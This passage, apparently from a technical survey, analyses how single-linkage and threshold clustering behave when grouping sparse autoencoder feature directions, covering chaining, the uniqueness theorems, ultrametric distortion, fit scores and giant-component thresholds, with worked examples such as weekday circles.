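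Document retrieval had a better measure, relevance to a request, which is judged independently of the clustering. Van Rijsbergen's textbook *Information retrieval* (1979) starts from the hypothesis that closely associated documents tend to be relevant to the same requests. One can test this by comparing the similarities between pairs of relevant documents with those between relevant and irrelevant ones. Van Rijsbergen considered most experiments in document clustering "moderately successful but by no means conclusive".

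The textbook nevertheless put theoretical soundness ahead of efficiency and recommended single linkage, on the basis of Jardine and Sibson's work. It states that single linkage meets three requirements: new objects should be unlikely to alter the groups drastically, small errors in the descriptions should have small effects, and the order of the objects should not matter. The first requirement can fail badly at a given cut, since adding feature G to a set of six merged everything. The textbook also limits its recommendation to hierarchical methods that start from a table of distances, so it does not cover methods that work on decoder directions themselves, such as assigning each one to the nearest of several centres.

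There was some evidence on each side. Hodson and colleagues (1966) found single linkage unsatisfactory when intermediates lay between clusters. Cormack thought it would be a highly informative test to split a dataset's variables or items into subsets and cluster each one separately. In the example he praised, by Lange and colleagues, single linkage did much better than association analysis, a method that Williams himself had developed with Lambert. Association analysis divides a collection by the presence or absence of one attribute at a time, so this result doesn't show how single linkage compares with average linkage.

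### Overlapping clusters as a remedy

Jardine and Sibson thought chaining could be reduced, and in 1968 they proposed a family of methods that let clusters overlap, provided that no two clusters share more than $k-1$ items. At a given cut, the procedure starts with every set of items that are all linked to one another and to which no other item can be added. It then combines any two sets that share $k$ or more items, and repeats this until no two sets share that many.

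With $k=1$, two sets merge if they share a single item, which gives single linkage. With $k=2$, they must share at least two. In the seven-feature example, a cut at 0.40 gives three sets whose members are all linked to one another: ABC, CDG and DEF. ABC shares only C with CDG, and CDG shares only D with DEF, so all three remain separate with $k=2$. Single linkage would put all seven features in one group. The overlapping version keeps both original groups and shows the bridge between them.

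The result of this remedy depends on the cut. At 0.5, the similarities of A with C and D with F are too weak to count, and the same procedure returns six overlapping pairs. The remedy also stops only narrow chains. If each feature in a long row is linked to the next two, neighbouring sets of three share two members, so $k=2$ still joins the entire row. That may be the right result for a concept that really is a continuous range.

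Larger values of $k$ represent the original similarities more faithfully but make the clusters harder to understand. Cormack pointed out that when $k$ is one less than the number of items, there is no distortion but also almost no understanding. Van Rijsbergen also objects that overlapping systems take longer to build and need more storage than hierarchies.

According to Cormack, Sibson's 1970 conditions lead to the whole family of overlapping methods. Single linkage is the only member left when the user also requires that clusters not overlap. A feature with several meanings, such as Grandien and colleagues' "pool", is a good reason to allow overlap.

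### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Later mathematicians returned to the idea of choosing a method by its properties. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg considered methods that take a table of distances and return one set of groups, without a tree. Martínez-Pérez gives his conditions as follows:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same positive number doesn't change the groups.
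- Richness: for any possible division of the items into groups, some table of distances produces it.
- Consistency: shrinking distances within the groups and stretching distances between them doesn't change the groups.

Kleinberg proved that no method can satisfy all of them. Scale invariance and richness conflict even when there are only two items. Scale invariance requires the same answer whatever the distance between the items, so the method must either always join them or never join them, but richness requires both answers to be possible. With more items, the conflict also involves consistency.

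Single linkage can satisfy any two of the conditions, depending on how one cuts the tree. Cutting it into a fixed number of groups violates richness, because this rules out divisions into any other number. Cutting at a fixed distance violates scale invariance. Cutting at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency, because moving two groups apart raises the cut and may merge other groups.

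The theorem is less of a problem for SAE features than its name suggests. A cosine threshold of 0.5 violates scale invariance, but cosines already have a fixed scale from −1 to 1, so there is no reason to rescale them. The method still satisfies richness and consistency. Neither condition prevents chaining, though, because consistency concerns changes to the distances between existing items, not the addition of new ones.

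### Carlsson and Mémoli's uniqueness theorem

Returning a whole tree avoids the impossibility. Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, proved that exactly one hierarchical method satisfies three conditions of their own, and that it is single linkage. In the version that Martínez-Pérez gives, with some names added here, the conditions are:

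- The two-item condition: if there are only two items, they join at the distance between them.
- The mapping condition: if one matches every item in a dataset to an item in another, and no distance becomes larger, then no joining distance becomes larger either.
- The separation condition: no two items join at less than the smallest distance in the table.

The first half of the proof shows that items can't join later than under single linkage. If the longest link on a path between two items has length $t$, then by the two-item condition the ends of each link would join at $t$ or less if they were alone. By the mapping condition, putting them back among the other items can't raise that level. Since each step on the path joins at $t$ or less, the tree also joins the two ends of the path at $t$ or less.

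The second half shows that items can't join earlier. Suppose single linkage joins two items at $t$. Group items that are connected by a path of links shorter than $t$, and replace each group with a single point. The two items belong to different groups, and all the points are at least $t$ apart. The separation condition prevents these points from joining below $t$, and the mapping condition then implies the same for the original items. The joining distance must therefore be exactly $t$.

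Average and complete linkage satisfy the two-item and separation conditions but fail the mapping condition. Martínez-Pérez shows that a weaker mapping condition is enough to distinguish single linkage from these two methods. Under the weaker condition, adding items to a dataset never raises the joining distance between existing items.

In the seven-feature example, average linkage joins B and C at a similarity of 0.55 when G is absent. When G is included and is slightly closer to C than B is, average linkage joins B and C at only 0.40. This violates the condition, which does not allow a new feature to lower the similarity at which B and C join.

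Someone classifying features need not accept such a rule, because a new feature can reveal that C has a closer relative than B, and it seems reasonable for a method to then place C elsewhere. The first half of the proof also shows that the rule requires chaining. Each neighbouring pair must join at its own distance whatever else is present, so the ends of a chain must join as well. The theorem is therefore not an independent argument for tolerating chains. Someone looking for compact groups should reject the mapping condition, though it will seem natural to anyone who believes that a concept family is a connected range.

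### Stability and bridging features

Carlsson and Mémoli also proved that single linkage is stable, meaning that if two datasets are close in Gromov–Hausdorff distance, their single-linkage trees are close too. This might seem to protect against features such as G. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance can compare datasets with different numbers of items. It pairs every item in each dataset with at least one item in the other, compares the distances between items in one dataset with the distances between their partners in the other, and uses the pairing for which these distances disagree least.

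Adding a feature that nearly duplicates an existing one is a small change, because the two can be matched to the same feature. G is a large change because no existing feature is close enough to stand in for it. Its nearest neighbours, C and D, are each 0.45 away, where distance is one minus similarity. The theorem does not guarantee that the tree will stay nearly the same after a large change. The joining distance between A and F falls only from 0.55 to 0.45, but that is enough to cross the cut.

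Adding more bridging features can make the effect arbitrarily large. C and D have a cosine of 0.45, or an angle of about 63 degrees. One feature exactly halfway between them would give two links of 0.85, and two evenly spaced features would give three links of 0.93. The groups ABC and DEF would then join at a higher similarity than any two members of the same group have, even though the cosine between C and D would still be 0.45.

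A simple calculation shows how quickly random background items can build such a bridge. Suppose two dense groups lie 4 units apart on a line, the cut links items up to 1 unit apart, and $n$ background items fall at random in the gap. Single linkage joins the groups if no empty stretch is longer than 1 unit, which has probability

$$P(n)=\sum_{j=0}^{3}(-1)^j\binom{n+1}{j}\left(1-\frac{j}{4}\right)^n$$

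This is about 3% for 5 background items, 43% for 10 and 93% for 20. The two groups have not changed, but a larger sample has made them almost certain to merge.

Decoder directions lie in a space with far more dimensions than a line. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so random features would almost never bridge two clusters at a threshold of 0.5. Features that combine two concepts, such as "red triangle", are a more likely cause of chaining. Larger dictionaries could contain more of these features, and under single linkage, adding a feature can never undo a merge.

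Changing single linkage to resist chaining can make it unstable. Martínez-Pérez studied two modified versions that account for how densely items are packed, and the main one loses single linkage's stability in the Gromov–Hausdorff sense. He also reports a proof that no stable method in a broad class based on the single-linkage distance solves this kind of chaining.

### Tests on planted clusters

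Artificial data with known clusters offer a more direct comparison. Cormack noted in 1971 that there were surprisingly few such studies. He cites one by the statistician David Wishart, who used four well-separated clusters of points drawn from two-variable normal distributions. The correlation coefficient and several other similarity measures failed to separate the clusters, and Wishart recommended against using those measures at all. His advice was too broad for the correlation coefficient. When each item has only two values, the correlation between two items is always +1 or −1, so the coefficient could hardly have separated four clusters. The result provides little evidence about a measure such as phi, which correlates two features over thousands of tokens.

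Larger comparisons followed. Kuiper and Fisher (1975) compared six clustering procedures in simulations. Milligan (1980) constructed cohesive, well-separated clusters, added six types of error, and tried to recover the clusters with fifteen algorithms. The hierarchical methods were sensitive to different types of error, so no single ranking held under all conditions.

The results of these studies also depend on the shape of the clusters the researcher plants. Normal distributions produce round or oval clouds, which suit methods that look for compact groups. A planted family shaped like a long curve would favour single linkage. A low score for single linkage on compact clusters is therefore good evidence against using it to find base64 features, but poor evidence about how well it finds features that span a range, such as temperature.

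### Chaining as the method's principle

Many defenders of single linkage agree that it behaves as described above but deny that this is a fault. Cormack distinguishes two ideas of a cluster, internal cohesion and external isolation. Single linkage guarantees isolation but was never meant to ensure cohesion. On this view, long groups are no more a fault than complete linkage's occasional separation of close neighbours.

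Cormack quotes an example from Gengerelli (1963) that supports this. Two dense clusters of buildings with empty land between them are clearly two villages. If buildings fill that land, the separate names feel artificial and there is really one settlement. A method that still returned two villages would cut up a continuous whole, which Cormack calls dissection rather than classification. Coleman and MacRae (1960) similarly found that groups in social networks consisted largely of "chains of choices" and looked more like an octopus than a set of separate cliques.

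The village example also shows where the defence is weakest. A built-up street between two villages makes them one place and a single farmhouse halfway along the road does not, but single linkage treats the two cases alike if the distances are short enough. Some critics therefore regarded isolated intermediates as noise. Wishart proposed setting aside items in sparse regions before clustering, and Shepherd and Willmott (1968) suggested letting an item join a group only if it is similar to several members.

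A narrow bridge is even less trustworthy with SAE features, because the bridging feature may be an accident of training. In Paulo and Belrose's Llama dictionary, features reappeared at a rate of 30%. If that rate applied independently to three features that formed the only bridge between two groups, all three would reappear less than 3% of the time. A real range might still survive, since other features could fill it in the new dictionary, but two groups that had merged through an accidental bridge would usually separate.

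## How far a tree distorts the distances it was built from

A dendrogram distorts some distances even without a bridging feature such as G. Features A to F have 15 pairwise distances, but their dendrogram has only five merges, so it can show at most five different distances.

### The ultrametric inequality

In every dendrogram, the joining distances $u$ between any three items satisfy the ultrametric inequality:

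$$u(x,z)\le\max\{u(x,y),\,u(y,z)\}$$

Suppose that in a dendrogram $x$ and $y$ join at 0.3, and $y$ and $z$ join at 0.5. Groups never split as the level rises, so at 0.5 $x$ and $z$ are both in the same group as $y$ and must have joined each other by then. The ordinary triangle inequality would let $x$ and $z$ be up to 0.8 apart.

Conversely, every ultrametric defines a dendrogram. At each level $r$, two items are in the same group if their distance is at most $r$. The ultrametric inequality prevents these groups from overlapping, and raising $r$ can only merge them. *The Shape of Data and Probability Measures* (2015) explains that dendrograms and ultrametrics correspond one to one. Measuring how well any dendrogram can fit a set of features therefore means measuring how close their distances are to an ultrametric.

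### Why single linkage only moves items closer

Single linkage joins two items at distance $u_*$, the longest link on the minimax path between them. This can't exceed their original distance $d$, because the direct link is also a path.

Among ultrametrics that never exceed $d$, $u_*$ is the largest for every pair. Let $v$ be any ultrametric that never exceeds $d$. Applying the ultrametric inequality repeatedly along the minimax path from $x$ to $y$ shows that $v(x,y)$ is at most the largest value of $v$ on any link of the path. Since $v$ never exceeds $d$, that value is at most the longest link under $d$, which is $u_*(x,y)$. Mathematicians call $u_*$ the subdominant ultrametric, and *On Hamming-Lipschitz Type Stability of the Subdominant (Minmax) Ultrametric* (2026) describes single linkage as a way to compute it.

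Single linkage can therefore understate the distance between two features but never overstate it. For example, A and F join at a distance of 0.55 but are 0.95 apart. A large joining distance is good evidence that two features differ, but a small one is weak evidence that they are alike. Complete linkage can overstate distances but never understates them.

*Tangles and Hierarchical Clustering* (2022) points out that single linkage returns the original distances $d$ unchanged if they already form an ultrametric. Any gap between $d$ and the single-linkage distances $u_*$ is therefore a sign that the data are not perfectly hierarchical.

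### Seven points on a circle

In this example, seven points are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1. The straight-line distance between points $k$ steps apart is $2\sin(\pi k/7)$. The last column of the table uses a correction derived in the next part.

| Steps apart | Number of pairs | True distance | Single linkage | Best ultrametric by largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 1.409 |
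| 2 | 7 | 1.564 | 0.868 | 1.409 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.950 | 0.868 | 1.409 |

Links of 0.868 connect all the points, so single linkage joins them all at that level. The tree has one merge and does not show the order of the points. It understates the longest distances by 1.082, or a factor of 2.25. If the points were the days of the week, single linkage would correctly put them in one family, but its dendrogram would not show that Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Thursday.

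### The best ultrametric by largest error

Single linkage never overstates a distance, so raising all its levels by the same amount can reduce its worst error. Let $g$ be the largest gap between an original distance and its joining distance. The best correction adds half of it to every pair of different items:

$$\hat u(x,y)=u_*(x,y)+\frac{g}{2},\qquad g=\max_{x,y}\,[\,d(x,y)-u_*(x,y)\,]$$

Adding a constant to every level preserves the ultrametric inequality. If $g$ is the largest error of single linkage, adding $g/2$ makes the errors range from $-g/2$ to $g/2$, which halves the largest error.

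No ultrametric can keep every error below $g/2$, where $g$ is the largest gap between a pair's direct distance and its minimax path distance $u_*$. Let $x$ and $y$ be the pair with that gap, and suppose an ultrametric $v$ has no error above $\varepsilon$. Each link on their minimax path is at most $u_*(x,y)+\varepsilon$ under $v$, so by the ultrametric inequality $v(x,y)$ is too. Their direct distance is $u_*(x,y)+g$, so $v(x,y)$ is at least $u_*(x,y)+g-\varepsilon$. Both bounds can hold only if $\varepsilon$ is at least $g/2$.

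*A Robust Model for Finding Optimal Evolutionary Trees* (Farach, Kannan and Warnow, 1993) gave a fast algorithm for the problem, and *l∞-Approximation via Subdominants* (Chepoi and Fichet, 2000) simplified it to the half-gap formula. On the circle, the formula sets the tree distance between every pair to 1.409 and halves the largest error from 1.082 to 0.541.

Among features A to F, the pair A and F has the largest gap between tree similarity and original similarity, at 0.40. The formula lowers every joining similarity by half that gap, or 0.20, so A and B join at 0.60 instead of 0.80, and ABC joins DEF at 0.25 instead of 0.45. This correction makes the levels more accurate but can't undo chaining, because the merges and their order stay the same.

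Other trees may fit equally well. Suppose E and F join at 0.70 and D joins them at 0.55, while the rest of the corrected tree stays the same. The largest error is still 0.20, even though this tree joins E and F (similarity 0.65) before D and E (0.75). Every best-fitting tree in this example separates ABC from DEF, so the division between the two groups is more reliable than the order of merges inside DEF.

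*L-Infinity optimization to Bergman fans of matroids with an application to phylogenetics* (Bernstein, 2017) cites a proof that, for some tables of distances between $n$ items, the ultrametrics that tie for best fit include $\frac{1}{3}(2n-3)!!$ different tree shapes. Here $(2n-3)!!$ is the product of the odd numbers from 1 to $2n-3$. For six items, that is 315 shapes, a third of the 945 possible binary trees.

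The best fit can also be unstable. In *Temporal Hierarchical Clustering*, Dey, Rossi and Sidiropoulos (2017) gave an example where an arbitrarily small change in the data made the original algorithm of Farach and colleagues move one pair's tree distance from 2 to just over 5. They recommended the subdominant instead and accepted its larger error. The half-gap formula avoids this trade-off. If no original distance changes by more than $\varepsilon$, neither $u_*$ nor $g/2$ changes by more than $\varepsilon$, so the corrected levels change by at most $2\varepsilon$.

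The largest error is a strict criterion for a dictionary with hundreds of millions of feature pairs, because a single pair determines the score. Total and squared error are less sensitive to any one pair, but minimising either is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. *Fitting Distances by Tree Metrics Minimizing the Total Error* (2021) provides a fast method that keeps the total error within a constant factor of the minimum.

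### Lines, cycles and random trees

The distortion can grow without limit. If $n$ points lie on a line, each 1 unit from the next, the ends are $n-1$ apart, but single linkage joins them at 1. With 100 points, a distance of 99 becomes 1. Even the best ultrametric, which puts every pair at 50, is off by 49 for both the ends and the neighbours.

Rescaling the tree does not help. If an ultrametric never understates a distance, it must place the ends of the line at least $n-1$ apart. By the ultrametric inequality, some pair of neighbours must then also be at least $n-1$ apart. The distortion of such a tree is the largest factor by which it stretches any distance, so here it is at least $n-1$.

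Decoder directions scaled to length 1 are at most 2 apart, so they can't form an ever longer line. The relative error can still grow as a larger dictionary fills the same range with more closely spaced features. For example, 100 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 are 0.063 from their neighbours and 2 from the point opposite. Single linkage assigns every pair a distance of 0.063, so it understates the longest distances by a factor of 32.

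These limits apply to dendrograms. In a spanning tree drawn as a network, the distance between two features can instead be read as the length of the path between them. Features that lie along a line then have no distortion, because the line is already a tree.

A spanning tree still distorts distances when the points lie on a circle. With seven points, it keeps six of the seven links between neighbours. The two points at the ends of the missing link are 0.868 apart, but the path between them along the tree is 5.21 long, six times as far. All seven links are the same length, so the order in which the program sorts them determines which pair of neighbours ends up at opposite ends of the drawing.

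A more elaborate tree would not solve the problem for long cycles. *Online Probabilistic Metric Embedding* (2024) quotes a theorem that Rabinovich and Raz proved in 1998. If $n$ items form a cycle and distance is the number of steps between them, every tree has a distortion of at least $n/3-1$. This bound is 99 for 300 items but only 1.33 for seven, so it matters more for long cycles than for short ones such as the days of the week.

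Choosing a tree at random gives much better results on average. Richard Karp observed that one can delete a randomly chosen link from the cycle. Two neighbours then stay 1 step apart with probability $(n-1)/n$ and become $n-1$ steps apart with probability $1/n$. Their expected distance is

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot 1+\frac{1}{n}\cdot(n-1)=\frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

which is always less than 2. According to *Clan Embeddings into Trees, and Low Treewidth Graphs* (2021), Fakcharoenphol, Rao and Talwar extended the idea to any set of $n$ items, with an expected distortion that grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Their random trees are in fact ultrametrics. *Stochastic Embeddings of Graphs into Trees* (2023) notes that some networks need logarithmic distortion, so no general method can improve on that rate.

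A paper about SAE features usually shows only one tree, and the guarantee for random trees does not bound the distortion of every pair in that tree. *Embedding Metrics into Ultrametrics and Graphs into Spanning Trees* explains that such guarantees carry over to a single tree only for the average distortion over all pairs. A single ultrametric can therefore be reasonably accurate for most pairs but badly wrong for a few.

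Single linkage does not search for that tree. On the line of 100 points, the average distance is about 34, but single linkage assigns every pair a distance of 1. Averaging its results over slightly different versions of the data would not remove this error, because single linkage is stable and returns nearly the same distances each time. If an argument depends on two features being close in a published tree, the researchers should also report the original distance between those features.

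### Two scores for a whole tree

The cophenetic correlation, which Sokal and Rohlf introduced in 1962, summarises how well the tree fits the original distances over all pairs. PRIMER-e's *Cophenetic correlation* defines it as the Pearson correlation between the original distances and the corresponding distances in the dendrogram. A value of 1 means the dendrogram distances are an exact increasing linear function of the original distances.

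The single-linkage tree for features A to F has a cophenetic correlation of 0.86. Adding G, which bridges the two groups, lowers it to 0.76. This drop reflects some of the distortion G causes, but few readers would guess from it that the two groups had merged completely at a cut of 0.5.

Adding a constant to every level doesn't change the correlation, which James Farris analysed in 1969, so the correlation can't show that single linkage makes everything look too close. It also favours average linkage, which sets each level to the mean distance between the groups that merge. For a given tree shape, those levels maximise the correlation. In the example without G, average linkage scores 0.87, barely above single linkage, although it joins ABC to DEF at a similarity of 0.23 instead of 0.45. On the seven-point circle, the correlation is undefined for the single-linkage tree, because all the tree's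 distances are equal and a correlation requires variation.

A high correlation between the tree's distances and the original ones can come almost entirely from one large division. Suppose 100 features form two groups of 50, with average distances of 0.5 within the groups and 1.2 between them, and random variation with a standard deviation of 0.05. A tree that shows only this division, with one distance for every pair within a group and another for every pair across groups, has a correlation of about 0.99. That correlation would be no evidence for any smaller family on the tree.

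Dasgupta (2015), in *A cost function for similarity-based hierarchical clustering*, proposed a score that ignores the levels and judges only the shape of the tree. For each pair, one finds the smallest branch that contains both items and multiplies their similarity by the number of items on that branch:

$$\text{cost}(T)=\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\times(\text{number of items on the smallest branch with both } i \text{ and } j)$$

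A low cost means that similar items share small branches. For the tree that joins ABC to DEF, the calculation is:

| Pairs | Total similarity | Items on the branch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.80 | 2 | 1.60 |
| A–C, B–C | 1.10 | 3 | 3.30 |
| D–E | 0.75 | 2 | 1.50 |
| D–F, E–F | 1.05 | 3 | 3.15 |
| The nine pairs between the groups | 2.10 | 6 | 12.60 |
| All pairs | 5.80 | | 22.15 |

A staircase tree that starts with A and B and then adds C, D, E and F one at a time has a score of 24.90, which is worse than the score of the tree with two groups.

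Dasgupta proved two results that make the cost attractive. If all items are equally similar, every binary tree has the same cost, so the cost does not favour one hierarchy over another when the data have none. If links occur at random but are more likely within planted clusters than between them, the trees with the lowest expected cost separate the clusters before dividing any of them.

The cost is less helpful when items vary along a continuous range. For example, eight items might lie in a row, with a similarity of 1 between neighbours and 0 between all other pairs. Halving the row repeatedly gives a tree with a cost of 24, while removing one item at a time from the end gives a tree with a cost of 35. The first tree scores better, but the boundary in the middle of the row is no more meaningful than any other. Single linkage would join all eight items at once, so a program that only makes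 binary merges could return either tree.

Finding the tree with the lowest cost is also NP-hard. *A Revenue Function for Comparison-Based Hierarchical Clustering* (2022) describes a guarantee for average linkage based on revenue, which is the number of items times the total similarity, minus the cost. The tree in the table has a revenue of 6 × 5.80 − 22.15 = 12.65. If no similarity is negative, average linkage achieves at least a third of the highest possible revenue. Cosines between decoder directions can be negative, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to them.

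Neither score accounts for what the features mean. Grandien and colleagues mention both as related measures from hierarchical clustering, but they evaluate SAE hierarchies with their own tests, such as how often a parent feature is active when its child is.

### Good fit without a hierarchy

In high dimensions, distances can be almost ultrametric even if the data contain no groups. Murtagh (2008), in *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data*, measured this by sampling 300 triangles from each of several artificial datasets. He counted a triangle as ultrametric if its two largest angles differed by no more than about 2 degrees, which means it was either nearly equilateral or nearly isosceles with a short base.

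The table compares 100 uniformly distributed points with 200 points in two well-separated clusters.

| Dimensions | No clusters: ultrametric | No clusters: equilateral | Two clusters: ultrametric | Two clusters: equilateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | 3% | 8% | 0% |
| 200 | 36% | 20% | 23% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 84% | 83% | 62% | 20% |
| 20,000 | 94% | 94% | 96% | 22% |

At 20,000 dimensions, the share of ultrametric triangles is almost the same with and without clusters, but the kind of triangle differs. Without clusters, nearly all are equilateral, because all points are about equally far apart. With two clusters of equal size, about a quarter of random triangles have all three corners in one cluster, which explains the 22% that are equilateral. The others have one short side within a cluster and two long sides between the clusters.

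Murtagh concludes that very high-dimensional data have a simple, hierarchical structure. This is only trivially true of the data without clusters. If all distances are equal, they satisfy the ultrametric inequality, but the dendrogram has a single level and no families. Small random differences in the distances will still make single linkage draw a tree with many branches, which illustrates Cormack's point that any collection can be dissected, even one that can't be classified.

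The same problem affects decoder directions. Among 36,864 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, nearly all cosines would lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the distances would range from about 1.34 to 1.48. The half-gap formula would then give a largest error of at most about 0.07. For the seven points on a circle, which do have real structure, the smallest possible error is 0.541, more than seven times as large.

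## Clusters formed by a similarity threshold

Some studies group SAE features without building a tree, by taking the connected components above a similarity threshold. This is equivalent to single linkage cut at one level. This method can fail suddenly, because lowering the threshold slightly can join most of a dictionary into one component.

### When a giant component forms

Suppose a dictionary has $n$ features, and each pair is linked independently with the same small probability $p$. Each feature then has about $c=np$ links. Following links from one feature leads to about $c$ others, then to about $c^2$ more, and so on. This search soon runs out of new features if $c$ is below 1, but it can reach a large share of the dictionary if $c$ is above 1.

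Call that share $S$. A feature stays outside the giant component only if none of its links leads into it, which has probability $e^{-cS}$, so

$$S=1-e^{-cS}$$

For $c$ up to 1, the only solution is $S=0$. At $c=2$ the giant component holds 80% of the features, and at $c=3$ it holds 94%.

A giant component forms when features average one link each, and nearly all features have joined it when the average reaches ten. The last to join are those with no links. If features average $c$ links, each has none with probability of about $e^{-c}$, so the expected number of isolated features among $n$ is about $ne^{-c}$. This falls to 1 when $c$ equals the natural logarithm of $n$, which is about 10.1 for 25,000 features.

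### The thresholds for 25,000 random directions

To turn these averages into cosines, one needs the probability that two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a cosine of at least $\tau$. Hu (2026), in *Dimension-uniform Connectivity Laws and Hitting Times for Spherical Random Geometric Graphs*, gives the exact formula, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial:

$$p(\tau)=\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma((d-1)/2)}\int_{\tau}^{1}(1-z^2)^{(d-3)/2}\,dz$$

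In 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2's activation vectors, the cosine between two random directions is close to normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. For an average of one link per feature, the probability $p$ that two features are linked must be $1/25{,}000$. A normal variable exceeds 3.94 standard deviations with that probability, which gives a cosine threshold of 0.142. An average of 10.1 links requires $p=0.0405\%$, or 3.35 standard deviations, which gives a threshold of 0.121. The exact formula gives 0.1417 and 0.1205.

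| Threshold | Average links per feature | Predicted share in the largest component |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.37 | under 0.1% |
| 0.14 | 1.2 | 35% |
| 0.13 | 3.8 | 97% |
| 0.12 | 10.7 | nearly 100% |

The most similar of the 312 million pairs would have a cosine of about 0.21. Lowering the threshold from 0.21 to 0.15 therefore produces only small groups, but lowering it further to 0.13 joins almost the whole dictionary.

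The calculation assumes that links are independent, which isn't quite true of directions. If feature A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C are more likely than usual to be close. At a threshold of 0.142, two features with a common neighbour are linked about 0.04% of the time. This is roughly nine times the 0.004% rate for any two features, but still too rare to affect the result much.

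Bangachev and Bresler (2024) proved in *Sandwiching Random Geometric Graphs and Erdős-Rényi with Applications* that, with enough dimensions, graphs of random directions have nearly the same sharp thresholds as graphs with independent links. Their proof requires the number of dimensions to grow faster than $(\log n)^5$, which is already over 100,000 for this dictionary, so the result is only a guide here.

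Hu proved that the point at which everything connects is the same in any space of three or more dimensions. At an average of exactly $\log n$ links, the chance that no feature is left out approaches $1/e$, or 37%. This result also applies to very large $n$. A simulation with 25,000 random vectors could check both figures with little compute.

### Why real decoder directions need a better baseline

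*Testing thresholds for high-dimensional sparse random geometric graphs* (2021) suggests that random points on a high-dimensional sphere could serve as a benchmark for graphs built from feature vectors. This comparison is a useful first check for SAE features, but their decoder directions are not spread evenly over the sphere.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) measured how evenly feature directions are spread in 12 SAEs trained on GPT-2, one per layer, with 24,576 features each. If the directions were evenly spread, every axis of the space would account for 1/768 of their total squared length. The strongest axis accounted for 11 to 56 times that share, or 1.4% to 7.3% of the total.

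Two very different dictionaries could produce the 7.3%. In one, every feature has the same small projection onto the strongest axis. This raises the cosine between every pair, so the giant component forms at a threshold of about 0.20 instead of 0.14, although no two features are more related in meaning. In the other, about 1,800 features point in almost exactly the same direction and the rest are evenly spread. Those 1,800 would form a cluster at almost any threshold, and the cluster would reflect a real similarity.

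*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that decoder cosines were slightly higher overall than those of random vectors, with slightly more pairs at the high end. Even a slight excess matters, because linking one pair in 25,000 is enough to start a giant component.

The effect depends on where the extra links fall. If 25,000 features formed 250 separate families of 100, with every pair inside a family linked, each feature would have 99 links and no component would exceed 100 features. The critical average, meaning the average number of links per feature at which a giant component forms, also changes if features lie near a surface with few dimensions, where a feature's neighbours are often neighbours of each other. *The geometry of the giant component of random geometric graphs* (2026) treats this average as dependent on the dimension. For points scattered over a plane,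 it is about 4.5 rather than 1.

A threshold that works for one SAE may not suit another. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared the decoder directions of features that detect words beginning with "a" or with pairs of letters such as "ac". Their median cosine was 0.14 in an SAE with 32,768 features and 0.008 in one with 131,072. The larger SAE also allowed twice as many active features per token, so its width may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, a threshold of 0.1 would link many of these features in the smaller SAE and few in the larger one.

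The usual threshold of 0.5 is far above all of these chance levels. For 65,536 random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Mistral 7B, the giant component would form at a threshold of about 0.065.

### Do separate components span separate spaces?

Engels and colleagues offer a geometric reason for using connected components. They looked for concepts that need two or more dimensions and don't break down into simpler parts, such as a circle of weekdays. Latitude and longitude would fail their test because they vary independently. A set of dog breeds with one direction each would also fail, because only one breed is present at a time.

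The argument has two steps. First, if a threshold $T$ removes all the links between two clusters, every direction in one has a cosine below $T$ with every direction in the other, so the spaces the clusters span should be nearly at right angles. Second, each two-dimensional concept should end up in a single cluster. An SAE could represent a circle with two directions, but both would then have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE instead learns many directions around the circle, each similar enough to its neighbours to stay linked.

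The first step doesn't hold at a threshold as high as 0.5. For example, three directions could lie in a plane at 0, 50 and 120 degrees. The first two have a cosine of 0.64 and form a cluster. The third has cosines of −0.50 and 0.34 with them, so it stays separate even though it lies in the plane they span. Removing weak links also doesn't limit negative cosines, so a direction in one cluster could be exactly opposite to a direction in another.

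An appendix to the paper bounds the overlap between groups of at most $m$ directions when the cosine between any two distinct directions is at most $\delta$ in absolute value. The bound is $\delta m/(1-\delta m)$, which is undefined at $\delta=0.5$ even for groups of two. It also requires directions in the same group to be nearly orthogonal, which members of a cluster are not. Two components from a cut at 0.5 may well span separate spaces, but this has to be measured.

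The second step is more convincing, and it relies on chaining. Opposite points on a circle have a cosine of −1, so only the directions between them can link them into one component. For $m$ evenly spaced directions, neighbours have a cosine of $\cos(360°/m)$. This is 0.62 for seven directions and 0.31 for five, so a cut at 0.5 would keep the circle of seven whole and split the circle of five into single features. Real circles may hold together better, because Engels and colleagues found that the points also shared an "intensity" direction, which made the shape more like a cone.

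### The weekday and month circles

Engels and colleagues first tried the approach on artificial data with two circles in separate planes. The SAE's directions lined up almost exactly with the planes, and clustering sorted the directions by plane without error. This was an easy test because the researchers had set the number of clusters to two.

The GPT-2 analysis used spectral clustering instead of connected components. Spectral clustering divides features into a preset number of groups, chosen to have little total similarity between them. Because it counts all the links between groups, one stray link matters less than it does under single linkage. The analysis divided about 25,000 features from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters, of which roughly 500 were inspected. Three clusters gave clear circles, for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century. These successes support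 clustering by decoder direction, but not the use of connected components.

The researchers also gave every cluster two scores, one for how poorly its points separated into independent parts and one for how poorly they gathered near a line. Out of 1,000 clusters, weekdays ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Combining the two scores differently moved months down to 105th. A high score therefore helps identify clusters to examine, but a person still has to decide whether a cluster means anything.

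Mistral 7B's SAE had 65,536 features, too many for spectral clustering, so Engels and colleagues linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, deleted links below 0.5 and took the connected components as clusters. The two-neighbour limit can make these components smaller than single-linkage clusters. It gives some protection against chaining because it excludes a link between two dense groups when the feature at each end has two closer neighbours in its own group.

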